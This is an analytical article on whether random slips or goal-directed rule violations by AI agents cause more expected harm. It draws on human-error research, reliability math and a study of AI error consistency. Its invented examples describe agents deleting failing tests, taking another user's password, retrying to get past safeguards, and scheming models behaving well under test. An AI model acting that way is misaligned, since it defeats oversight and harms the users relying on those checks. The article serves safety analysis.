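# Random slips and goal-directed violations by AI agents: which does more harm

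## Slips, mistakes and violations

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things like run commands, browse websites and edit files, often over many steps with nobody watching each one. Companies use agents to write software, make purchases and compile research, and agents sometimes fail at all of these jobs. Some failures are accidents, while others happen because breaking a rule helped the agent finish its work. Comparing the harm done by each kind requires telling them apart, which can't be done from the damage alone.

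In one invented case, an agent is told to delete an outdated copy of a customer list, `customers_old.csv`, but it types `customers.csv` and deletes the current list. In another, an agent is told to repair a program until all of its automatic checks pass, and to leave the checks alone. One check keeps failing, so the agent deletes the file that contains it, and the remaining checks pass. Both agents destroyed a file that somebody needed, but only the second did so as a way to complete its task.

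### Reason's categories

Safety researchers had names for this difference long before AI agents existed. The best-known scheme comes from *Human Error* (1990) by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason defines an error as a planned series of actions or thoughts that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. A person hit by falling space debris, for example, has not made an error.

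An error is a slip, a lapse or a mistake, depending on what went wrong. In a slip, the plan was sound but the person carried it out incorrectly. In a lapse, the person forgot part of the plan. In a mistake, the person carried out the plan as intended, but the plan was bad. Reason returned to this scheme in his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, and the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives medical examples of each type. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, and a physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake. For AI agents, "slip" can cover lapses too, since an agent that loses track of an instruction has also departed from what it was trying to do.

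Violations differ from all of these because the person usually means to break the rule, but not to cause the bad result. Reason describes them in another chapter of the 2008 book, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, as usually "deliberate but non-malevolent" departures from safety rules. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, likewise says that violations are rarely sabotage and mostly come from wanting to get the job done efficiently.

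The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led Reason to the distinction. As Darby (2014) recounts in *Error Messages*, a review of one of Reason's later books, a slip at the start of a test left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators could not bring the power back up but deliberately continued, shutting down one safety system after another to keep conditions right for the test. Their aim was respectable, since they were testing a generator meant to keep the cooling pumps running in a power failure.

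Of the violations Reason describes, those he calls necessary apply well to AI agents, while others, such as speeding for the thrill, have no obvious counterpart. Necessary violations arise when regulators add prohibitions after each accident until the permitted actions are no longer enough to do the work. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together, but some couplings were so short that a shunter could join them only at the moment the buffers compressed. Shunters stood between the wagons anyway, and some died each year. An agent is in much the same position if its instructions require a passing check but the check is faulty, so that no permitted edit will make it pass.

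### The argument as four claims

According to one argument about AI agents, the deleted check is an example of the more dangerous kind of failure. The argument has four claims, each contrasting violations with slips.

1. Violations are purposeful. Crossing the limit moves the agent's task forward, whereas a slip contributes nothing to it.
2. Violations persist when something blocks them. The task is still unfinished and the reason for crossing the limit remains, so the agent looks for a way round. A slip has no such reason behind it, and the next attempt usually goes right.
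3. Violations recur across instances, the separate copies of a model at work on separate jobs. Copies in the same situation have the same reason to cross the limit and tend to do it in the same way. Slips fall here and there.
4. Violations grow more damaging with an agent's reach, meaning its skills, permissions, running time and number of copies. A more skilful agent is better at getting round a barrier, while skill makes slips rarer.

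If all four are true, expected harm (how often each kind of failure takes effect, times the damage it does) can rise while the number of errors falls.

The first claim is close to a definition. For the second, Chernobyl is a good human precedent. In Reason's explanation, people need not be reckless to break rules, because they weigh immediate benefits against costs that seem remote and unlikely. A barrier adds some effort but leaves the benefit unchanged. Research on drivers gives modest support to the broader claim that violations are more dangerous than errors. *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* (Parker, Reason and colleagues, 1995) surveyed more than 1,600 drivers and found that a tendency to commit violations predicted accidents, while a tendency to make errors did not. *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) pooled dozens of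 samples and found weak correlations with self-reported accidents for both, .13 for violations and .09 for errors.

The human evidence gives less support to the half of the argument about slips. Reason calls it a myth that errors are random. He became interested in the subject after spooning cat food into a teapot, and he insisted that this was not random, because making tea and feeding the cat were both habits and the cat had howled when his hand was over the pot. The same situations also lead different people into the same errors. Nearly everyone who has just answered a string of questions with oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke will answer "yolk" when asked for the white of an egg. British railway studies found that a very large share of the cases in which trains passed red signals occurred at a small number of signals. Individual slips at these signals were unpredictable, but the pattern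 over many trains was predictable and came from the signals' positions and poor visibility.

Nor do all slips correct themselves. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, sorted pilots' incident reports by type of error and found few slips among them. Her explanation was that pilots notice a slip and undo it before it grows into something worth reporting. Lapses were common in the reports, and in most cases air traffic control had to step in, because an action that never happened produces nothing to notice. So a wrong keystroke may well be self-limiting where a forgotten instruction is not. (The evidence on slips is indirect, since it rests on their absence from reports that pilots chose to file.)

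The fourth claim conflates permissions with skill. Reason points out that how bad an error turns out to be depends far more on circumstances than on psychology. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassed, but the same sort of slip at a reactor's controls can help destroy the reactor. Wider permissions therefore increase the harm from slips as well as violations, because an agent that can delete a whole database can do so through a typing error. Greater skill helps an agent get past a barrier, but it doesn't make a typing error more likely to hit something valuable.

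### Runs, instances and shared weights

The third claim depends on the fact that many copies of one AI model can work at once, which has no parallel in a human workforce. Many of today's agents run on language models, and a language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. Using the model afterwards means doing arithmetic with them on the text it receives, and this does not change the weights. A company can therefore put the same weights on thousands of computers, and each computer can use them for many jobs at once.

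An instance is one copy of the model working on a job. All instances have the same weights, but each has its own instructions, files and record of the steps taken so far. A run is one attempt by one instance at one task, from start to finish. Restarting the customer-list job from the beginning counts as a new run.

Reason observes that error rates vary little with age or sex, while the people most likely to bend rules form a fairly recognisable group, chiefly young men who rate their own skills highly. Employees who have had the same training still differ in their willingness to break rules, so if a few cut a corner, others will not, and one of them may object. Instances of one model do not differ in this way, so if training leaves the model willing to cross a limit, every instance shares that willingness.

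Shared weights spread other faults just as efficiently, so they are poor evidence that violations in particular do more harm. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) call such flaws system factors and note that a single one can lie behind a whole class of incidents. Their example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. The fault arose without any rule-breaking, after OpenAI's developers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself.

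The situation and chance vary between instances. A language model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random, from options that the weights make more or less likely. Two instances with identical instructions can therefore take different routes, and one may delete the wrong file where the other does not. The third claim is thus that violations depend more on weights and situation than slips do, and less on chance. Researchers can measure how much of an AI model's error is random.

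### Two tests that leave intention aside

Reason's categories all refer to what a person intended. Whether an AI agent intends anything is disputed, and the word is ambiguous even when applied to people. In *Human error and models of behaviour*, Massaiu (2006) separates three meanings: an intention can be a goal, a plan together with its goal, or a conscious state of mind. Only the last requires a view about an agent's inner life. Massaiu adds that observers can ascribe goals and plans from public evidence, as psychologists routinely do when they distinguish slips from mistakes. Ezell and colleagues similarly use "cognitive errors" to mean observable flaws in an agent's outputs or actions, without assuming a human-like mind.

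Other schemes avoid the difficulty by classifying only human intent. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts more than 200 recorded incidents by whether a person meant to cause harm. That is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but both deletions in the invented cases would count as unintentional because nobody meant harm.

Two tests on behaviour separate them. One is to repeat the run and see whether the failure comes back. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator needs for a faithful reconstruction: the exact version of the model, its complete inputs, and settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. To measure how often the failure recurs, the investigator has to vary the seed, because a run with the old seed may replay the old result. A failure that returns in 97 runs out of 100 is systematic, one that returns in a single run is close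 to random, and many will fall somewhere between. The investigator can also restart from the step just before the failure with one detail changed, to help find out what the failure depends on.

The other test is to block the agent's action and watch what it does next. If the computer refuses both deletions, the agent with the customer list will probably correct the name in its command, delete the old copy as it should have done at first, and carry on with its task without trying again to delete the current list. The agent with the failing check may repair the program or report that it cannot, and either response ends the violation. Or it may change a setting so that the check no longer runs, or alter the program to recognise the check and give the expected answer. Those are new means to the same forbidden end. Persistence here means continuing towards the end that the barrier was meant to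 prevent, and does not include ordinary perseverance with the job.

This test works only if the agent learns something from the barrier. An agent that wrongly believes a folder contains only rubbish is also acting on a plan, and if a command fails without explanation, it may well try another. That is a persistent mistake. If the refusal states that the folder holds live customer data and that agents must not delete it, the false belief can no longer explain a further attempt. Going round a clearly stated limit is therefore strong evidence of a violation. Stopping is only weak evidence against one, because an agent that gives up at the first refusal may still readily cross a limit when nothing is in the way.

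### Four combinations

Repeating a run shows how a failure is distributed across attempts, while blocking the action shows whether it served a goal. A failure that appears in only a few runs can still be goal-directed, and one that appears in every run may serve no goal.

| | Varies from run to run | Returns when the run is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| **Not goal-directed** | In one run out of 500, an agent types `customers.csv` instead of `customers_old.csv`. | Every instance reads 03/04 as 3 April where the company means 4 March, and deletes the wrong day's backup. |
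| **Goal-directed** | In one run out of 500, an agent deletes the failing check. In the others it repairs the program. | Every instance that lacks a password takes one from a colleague's private file. |

The argument is based on the top-left cell of the table for slips and the bottom-right cell for violations, and it can go wrong in the other two. The misread date recurs in every copy and does damage each time, but its regularity doesn't prove rule-breaking. It is a mistake, and a sentence explaining the date format would end it. The agent that deletes a check once in 500 runs commits a violation that looks random, and a test of fifty runs would most likely miss it. Over 10,000 runs it would still happen about twenty times, and each time the deletion would serve the task.

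Real failures can also change category partway through. HSE warns that some do not fit a single category, and Reason coined the word "misventions" for rule-breaking that rests on a mistaken belief. An agent might mistype a path, have the deletion refused, and then use an administrator's password to force it. The typing error is a slip and the use of the password is a violation. Similarly, the reactor at Chernobyl lost power before operators disabled its safety systems. If each run gets only one label, one of the two errors goes uncounted, so the categories are best applied to single actions.

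## How fewer failures can cause more expected harm

Companies can count an agent's failures fairly easily, but the count alone gives no idea of the damage. That also depends on how likely a failure is to get past the safeguards and how severe it is when it does. A safeguard is anything that can stop an action before it takes effect, such as a permission check or a manager who has to approve purchases. Multiplying the three quantities for each kind of failure, then adding up the results, gives the expected harm per million tasks:

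> expected harm = the sum, over all kinds of failure, of (number of failures) × (chance that one gets past the safeguards) × (severity)

This is an average over many sets of a million tasks, so any one set may turn out much better or worse.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a similar product to score agents built on 15 AI models. They multiply the chance that an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity when it does, a definition of risk they take from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). Their constraints cover slips and mistakes as well as violations, since charging a customer the wrong amount counts as a breach. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average. But their severity scale is too narrow to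 show the effect of reach. It runs from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a serious one, so the worst breach counts only four times as much as a minor one.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Per million tasks, an older agent makes 20,000 slips of severity 1 and commits 100 violations of severity 10, where one unit of harm is the damage from one slip. A safeguard stops 99% of attempts of either kind. The agent doesn't retry a blocked slip, but when a violation is blocked, it tries one other way before giving up.

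A newer agent is more skilful and has ten times the reach, so each of its failures does ten times as much damage. It makes only 2,000 slips and commits only 50 violations, but it tries 100 ways to carry out each violation.

| | Number per million tasks | Chance of getting past the safeguard | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older agent: slips** | 20,000 | 1% | 1 | 200 |
| **Older agent: violations** | 100 | 1.99% | 10 | about 20 |
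| **Newer agent: slips** | 2,000 | 1% | 10 | 200 |
| **Newer agent: violations** | 50 | 63% | 100 | about 3,170 |

The older agent's total expected harm is about 220 and the newer agent's is about 3,370, about fifteen times as high, even though total failures fell from 20,100 to 2,050.

Slips contribute 200 to each agent's total, because the newer agent makes a tenth as many and each is ten times as bad. The whole increase comes from violations. The newer agent attempts half as many, but each is ten times as severe and about 32 times as likely to succeed, so persistence is the largest factor. If the newer agent tried each violation only twice, its total would be about 300. The total of 3,370 also depends on reach. If the newer agent tried each violation 100 ways but its failures were no more severe than the older agent's, its total would be about 337.

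The newer agent's violations would have to become extremely rare for it to do no more harm than the older one. Its slips account for 200 of the 220 units, which leaves 20 for violations, and each violation causes an expected harm of about 63. That allows about 0.3 violations per million tasks, or one in every three million. Cutting violations by 99%, from 50 to 0.5 per million, would not quite be enough.

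Even if each agent's violations were only as severe as its slips, expected harm would more than double, from about 202 to about 517.

With other invented inputs, accidents cause more expected harm. *Risk Decomposition*, an online guide to delegating work to AI systems, estimates the expected damage from a research assistant made up of several AI components. Accidents account for $1,276 and defection for $494. The guide uses "defection" for cases where a system pursues something other than its user's interests, a wider category than violations because it includes scheming. The largest single item is buggy code, at $980, because it has a 4.9% chance of occurring and costs $20,000 each time. Defection dominates only in the coordinator, the component that hands out tasks and permissions. The guide gives each failure one fixed probability and doesn't account for repeated attempts, which are the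 reason violations cause more expected harm in the example of the two agents.

### What repeated attempts achieve

Suppose a safeguard lets each attempt through with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1.99% with two attempts, 9.6% with ten, 63% with 100 and 99% with 459.

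Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A safeguard might always work in 99 situations out of 100 and never work in the other one. It would still stop 99% of single attempts, but retrying would not help, because an agent that failed once would fail every time in that situation. The newer agent's violations would then contribute 50 units of expected harm instead of 3,170, bringing its total to 250.

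A failed attempt can also make the next one more likely to succeed, because the agent may learn from an error message which rule blocked the action. If the chance of success started at 1% and rose by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 43%, compared with 9.6% if every attempt had a 1% chance.

Tests of prompt injection show how some real defences hold up against repeated attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will follow them. The tests are only an analogy for an agent that keeps trying to get round a limit, because here the attacker is the one who persists and the model's own resistance is the barrier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm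 Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Retrying helped a great deal, but less than independence predicts, probably because some attacks had a good chance from the start and others had almost none.

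The attackers' chance of success rose about thirteenfold over 100 attempts. If the newer agent's chance rose by the same factor from 1%, its total would be about 870, a quarter of the original figure but still four times the older agent's.

Repeated attempts to get past a barrier help only if the barrier has a gap. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's figures for the later Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack got through 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed on all 200 attempts.

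A company can also limit persistence without improving the safeguard. If the first blocked violation stops the run and alerts a person, the newer agent gets one attempt at each violation instead of 100, and its total falls to 250. This works only if the safeguard can tell a violation from the harmless errors agents often run into. Otherwise, the company must either stop thousands of runs for slips or let the agent continue after a block.

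### When correlation adds to expected harm

The argument's third claim is that violations may also recur across instances. But failures often do no more harm when they happen together than when they happen separately.

If 1,000 instances each have a 0.001 chance of a particular failure, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001, or 1. This is true whether the failures are independent or always happen together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages (linearity of expectation). Correlation only changes how likely each number of failures is. If the failures are independent, there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one, and less than a 0.1% chance of more than five. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 instances fail.

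If each failure does one unit of damage regardless of the others, expected harm is 1 whether the failures are independent or perfectly correlated. Correlation raises expected harm when damage grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures. For example, a hospital can work around one missing set of records but may have to turn patients away if every set disappears on the same morning. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of simultaneous failures. Independent failures then do about 2 units of expected harm, because the average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average, and both are about 1 here. Perfectly correlated failures do 0.001 × 1,000², or 1,000 units.

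Correlation between failures lowers expected harm when damage grows more slowly than the number of failures. If 1,000 instances hold the same password, the first leak does all the damage. If each instance has a 0.1% chance of publishing it, the chance of at least one leak is 63% when failures are independent and 0.1% when they are perfectly correlated.

Recurrence across instances is not enough to show that violations do more harm than slips. It matters if the damage compounds, as when instances work on connected systems or overload the same repair staff. A company may also prefer many small losses to a remote chance of ruin, but that preference is a reason to look beyond expected harm, since the average loss can be the same for both.

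### Checks that fail together

Correlation can also defeat safeguards meant to back each other up. Suppose three checks examine every action and each misses 1% of the bad ones. If the misses are independent, all three miss one bad action in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If a tenth of the misses come from a cause that disables all three, that cause alone lets through one bad action in a thousand (0.1 × 0.01).

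Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on nuclear safety, defines it as multiple failures that result directly from a shared root cause, and cites the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The calculation for the three checks uses the beta-factor model, which Fleming (1974) set out in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. The model divides a component's probability of failure, Q, into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. The chance that three components all fail is ((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ. With Q at 1% and β at 10%, the first term is less than one in a million and the second is one in a thousand, so almost all of the risk of all three failing comes from the shared cause.

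The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. According to *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the model is reasonably accurate for up to three or four redundant components and generally overstates the risk beyond that. According to the NRC's current handbook, plant operators have mostly replaced it with more detailed models, but it can still help when data are scarce. Data on AI safeguards are very scarce, and the figure of a tenth is only an illustration.

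In real machinery, the shared fraction of failures can be below a tenth. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1% for one type of failure in motor-driven pumps at American nuclear plants, and at about 3.5% for failures with environmental causes, such as debris. If β were 1%, the three checks would all miss about one bad action in 10,000, which is still a hundred times the rate for independent checks.

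Checks that rely on AI models probably have more in common than pumps do. If a company asks several models to review an agent's work, they will tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Better reviewers are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models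 from the same developer.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes on questions and forecasts. They don't provide a value for β or any evidence about whether violations are especially likely to get past several checks.

A persistent agent is also more likely to find a weakness that several safeguards share. Suppose the company in the invented example replaces its single safeguard with three such checks. If the checks are independent, the newer agent's total falls from 3,370 to about 0.5. If a tenth of their misses share a cause, it falls only to about 500, assuming that each of the 100 attempts has a fresh chance of hitting the weak spot. With the same three checks and shared cause, the older agent's total would be about 22, so the newer agent would do more than twenty times as much harm, compared with fifteen times as much under the single safeguard.

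### Why systematic failures may be easier to fix

A failure that recurs is also easier to fix, which is a serious objection to the argument that violations do more harm. An engineer who can reproduce a failure can find its trigger, change something, and see whether the failure stops. Because the instances share their weights, one correction can reach all of them. A slip that occurs in one run out of 500 is much harder to fix, because a tester would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and roughly as many again to tell whether a repair had worked.

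Rabanser and colleagues take a similar view from aviation and nuclear engineering, where predictable failures are preferable to rarer ones that nobody can foresee. Their measurements partly fit this view. Over 24 months of model releases, recent models broke far fewer constraints in customer-service tasks, while agents' consistency from one run to the next improved little. They suggest that developers deliberately trained for safety, which would mean that targeted work on a known problem is effective. However, they inferred this from the pattern of results, and an AI model judged what counted as a breach.

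Nuclear plants have a longer record. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause failures in the American industry fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and that failures disabling a whole group of components fell from 5 a year to 0.5. The decline shows that shared failures can become less common, though the paper discusses it mainly as a problem for statisticians, who are running short of data, and does not say how much of it came from repairs.

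Some of the protection in nuclear plants comes from timing. In an example from the 1989 NRC manual, technicians service three pumps one month apart and test each pump a month after its service. If a technician makes an error on the first pump, the test will probably reveal it before the same error can disable the third pump, and possibly before it can disable the second. A company can similarly switch a few instances to a new model before the rest. The delay helps only if the failure appears during the trial, and a violation that occurs in one run out of 500 may not.

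The faster harm accumulates, the sooner the company has to fix its cause. Suppose the newer agent does a million tasks a month. Its violations then do about 3,170 units of expected harm a month, and its slips do 200 a month, or 2,400 over a year if nobody finds a way to reduce them. If the company ends the violations within about 23 days, they will do less harm over the year than the slips. To keep the newer agent's total harm for the year down to the older agent's, about 2,640 units, the company would have to end the violations in a little over two days. Two or three of them would already have succeeded by then.

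Quick repair is most plausible when a failure is easy to notice, and violations often are not. For example, an agent that deletes a failing check leaves a program that looks finished. A violation may also happen every time an agent meets a situation that no tester thought to create. If 1,000 instances meet that situation in the same hour, all of them may commit the violation before anyone can respond. If the first violation does permanent damage, repairing the agent afterwards will not undo it.

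Repairs are also less dependable when a failure serves a goal, because an agent blocked from one method may find another. A company that blocks each method in turn could spend months on a single fault. The repair has to remove the reason for the violation, for example by correcting a check that no permitted edit can satisfy, or by training the model to report that it cannot finish the task. If that succeeds, and the early damage is small or reversible, the ease of repair can outweigh both persistence and recurrence.

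Repetition is a simple remedy for random slips. A company can have three instances propose an action and carry it out only if at least two agree. If each instance slips 1% of the time, and the slips are independent, two or more will slip together only about 0.03% of the time. Voting does not catch a violation or mistaken belief that all three instances share, and it cannot undo an action that an instance has already taken. Voting with copies of one model removes only the error that varies from run to run, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the remaining error can be large. In the study, small models gave rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average, but the averages were off, and different models tended to be off on the same questions and in the same direction.

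## Are AI errors random? The 2026 study of error consistency

The argument about slips assumes that they fall at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, part of a research programme run by Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an AI model's error varies from one attempt to the next. They found that errors became less consistent as tasks grew longer, and inferred that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If that is right, random failures may deserve more worry than the argument gives them.

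### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the error of a repeated guess into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average guess and the truth, and variance is how widely the guesses scatter around their own average. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much has bias, while one that shows a different weight every time someone steps on it has variance. If error means the average squared distance from the truth, then:

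> error = bias² + variance

A multiple-choice answer can be written as a list of numbers, with 1 for the option the model picked and 0 for the others. If a question has four options and A is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and answer B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2, so each wrong answer has an error of 2 and each right answer has an error of 0. If a model answers A four times out of ten and B six times, its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), and the squared distance from that to the correct answer is the bias², 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The remaining 0.48 is variance.

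Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Here it is 0.48 ÷ 1.2, or 40%. For a whole set of questions, they divide the total variance by the total error. The invented results below show how the share varies.

| Ten answers (A is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B ten times** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| **A four times, B six times** | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
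| **A four times; B, C and D twice each** | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| **A nine times, B once** | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the bottom row makes the fewest errors and has the highest error-incoherence. The study's main measure for multiple-choice questions uses logarithms instead of squares, but Hägele and colleagues report the same pattern with both.

Error-incoherence depends on whether a failure recurs when the run is repeated, not on whether it served a goal. An agent that deletes a failing check once in 500 runs has committed a violation, but the deletion adds to variance. If every copy of a model misreads the same date, the error adds to bias even though no copy broke a rule.

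### What the study found

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all of which can write out their reasoning before answering. The tests included GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which has general-knowledge questions. Each model answered every question at least 30 times, with different random seeds and different example questions in the prompt.

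The models also worked as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent had up to an hour and 250 messages to repair each program, and the researchers recorded which of the program's automatic checks passed in each of 30 runs. Another set of questions concerned safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For the open-ended ones, the researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured only how much they varied, because bias could not be measured without a correct answer.

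Errors became less consistent with longer reasoning in every setting. The researchers measured length by how much a model wrote before answering or, on the software problems, by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length by almost the same amount for every size of Qwen3, although the larger versions got more questions right.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To check, the researchers split each question's attempts at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. By contrast, a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, possibly because a model with more room to reason can go back and correct itself.

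Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the same pattern. Bias and variance both shrank as models got larger, but on the hardest questions bias shrank faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

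A toy experiment showed the same result more clearly. The researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Increasing a model's size reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers think the larger models learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

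Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected from theory. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. For the model that answered A four times and B six times, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.015 and leave the bias² at 0.72. Error-incoherence would fall from 40% to 2%, but B would still be the most common answer. Hägele and colleagues point out that agents can seldom average over attempts, because they can't reset the world to its starting state each time.

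### Industrial accidents

In a summary for Anthropic's website, Hägele and colleagues illustrate their conclusion with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. They offer two reasons to expect such failures. First, language models produce text one piece at a time and don't naturally pursue goals, so developers have to train them to do so, which is hard. Second, variation builds up over a long run unless something corrects it.

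The conclusion has an important exception for bias that comes from a fault in the training objective itself, rather than from a model's departure from that objective. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks contained little of this bias, and they worry that it would dominate the errors of very capable models if developers chose objectives poorly. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. An agent that deletes a failing check is a typical case. The study therefore predicts fewer AIs that steadily pursue a goal nobody gave them, but not fewer violations by agents trying to finish a task.

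### The 2023 survey

The phrase "hot mess" comes from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also co-wrote the 2026 study. He questioned the common assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal relentlessly, arguing that humans are the smartest creatures on the planet and yet constantly sabotage themselves.

To test the idea, he recruited 14 researchers he knew from neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence. Others ranked it by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence.

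Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot and listed its weaknesses. The raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Clever behaviour may also look aimless to people who don't understand it, so a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but harder to understand. Other critics similarly argued that simple things like thermostats seem to have one clear goal because they can do almost nothing else.

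He also noted that a less coherent AI could still be more effective. He suggested that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. To use invented numbers, an AI with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% coherently has an effective capability of 30.

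### What the ratio leaves out

Error-incoherence is the share of an AI's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it doesn't measure how many errors the AI makes or how bad they are. RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, made this objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, giving the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. If the bias is already squared, the total error is 0.001001 and variance makes up 99.9% of it. Multiplying both numbers by 100 would make the total error a hundred times larger but leave the share at 99.9%.

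As a simplification, the numbers in the example can be read as failure rates, so that the model makes 1,000 random errors and one systematic error per million tasks. If each random error does one unit of damage, the systematic error does more expected harm than all the random errors combined if its damage exceeds 1,000 units. A figure of 99.9% is therefore compatible with either type of error doing more harm.

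One of the study's authors replied that RobertM's model would still be much better to have, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would probably differ between instances and change during a long run. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about many copies working towards the same bad end. It does not address a single severe failure, and the author made an exception for goals instilled by training. The authors also accepted that the term "coherence" had confused readers, and revised their summary to separate the share of error due to variance from the overall error rate.

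Critics also objected that consistently wrong answers may come from a lack of ability. In the toy experiment, the smallest models ended up far from the lowest point because they could not follow the path, and the measure counts this as bias, just as it would if they had deliberately headed elsewhere. The author who replied found the distinction unclear, since inability can itself produce a regular tendency. He defended simple measurements because trends in small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones. But the two causes call for different responses. A model that cannot do chemistry needs better training in chemistry, and its errors will not be attempts to get round a safeguard.

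Inconsistent behaviour can also serve a constant end. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies their throws to win. Similarly, an agent with a failing check might delete the check in one run, switch it off in another, and alter its expected answer in a third. Researchers would see variance if they recorded the method, but the same failure every time if they recorded whether the check still worked. According to the study, a scheming model, meaning one that hides its real goal, would appear as bias because it would reliably cause an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true if the researchers measure that outcome. A schemer that behaved well during the test would contribute neither bias nor variance, which is part of RobertM's complaint that the study excludes such models by assumption.

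The finding about reasoning length has drawn criticism too. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long chain can justify more. Answers reached through longer reasoning would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was used. The critic accepts the correlation between length and variation but doubts that it reveals anything about the models. The correlation alone is still useful to a company deciding how far to trust an agent with a long job.

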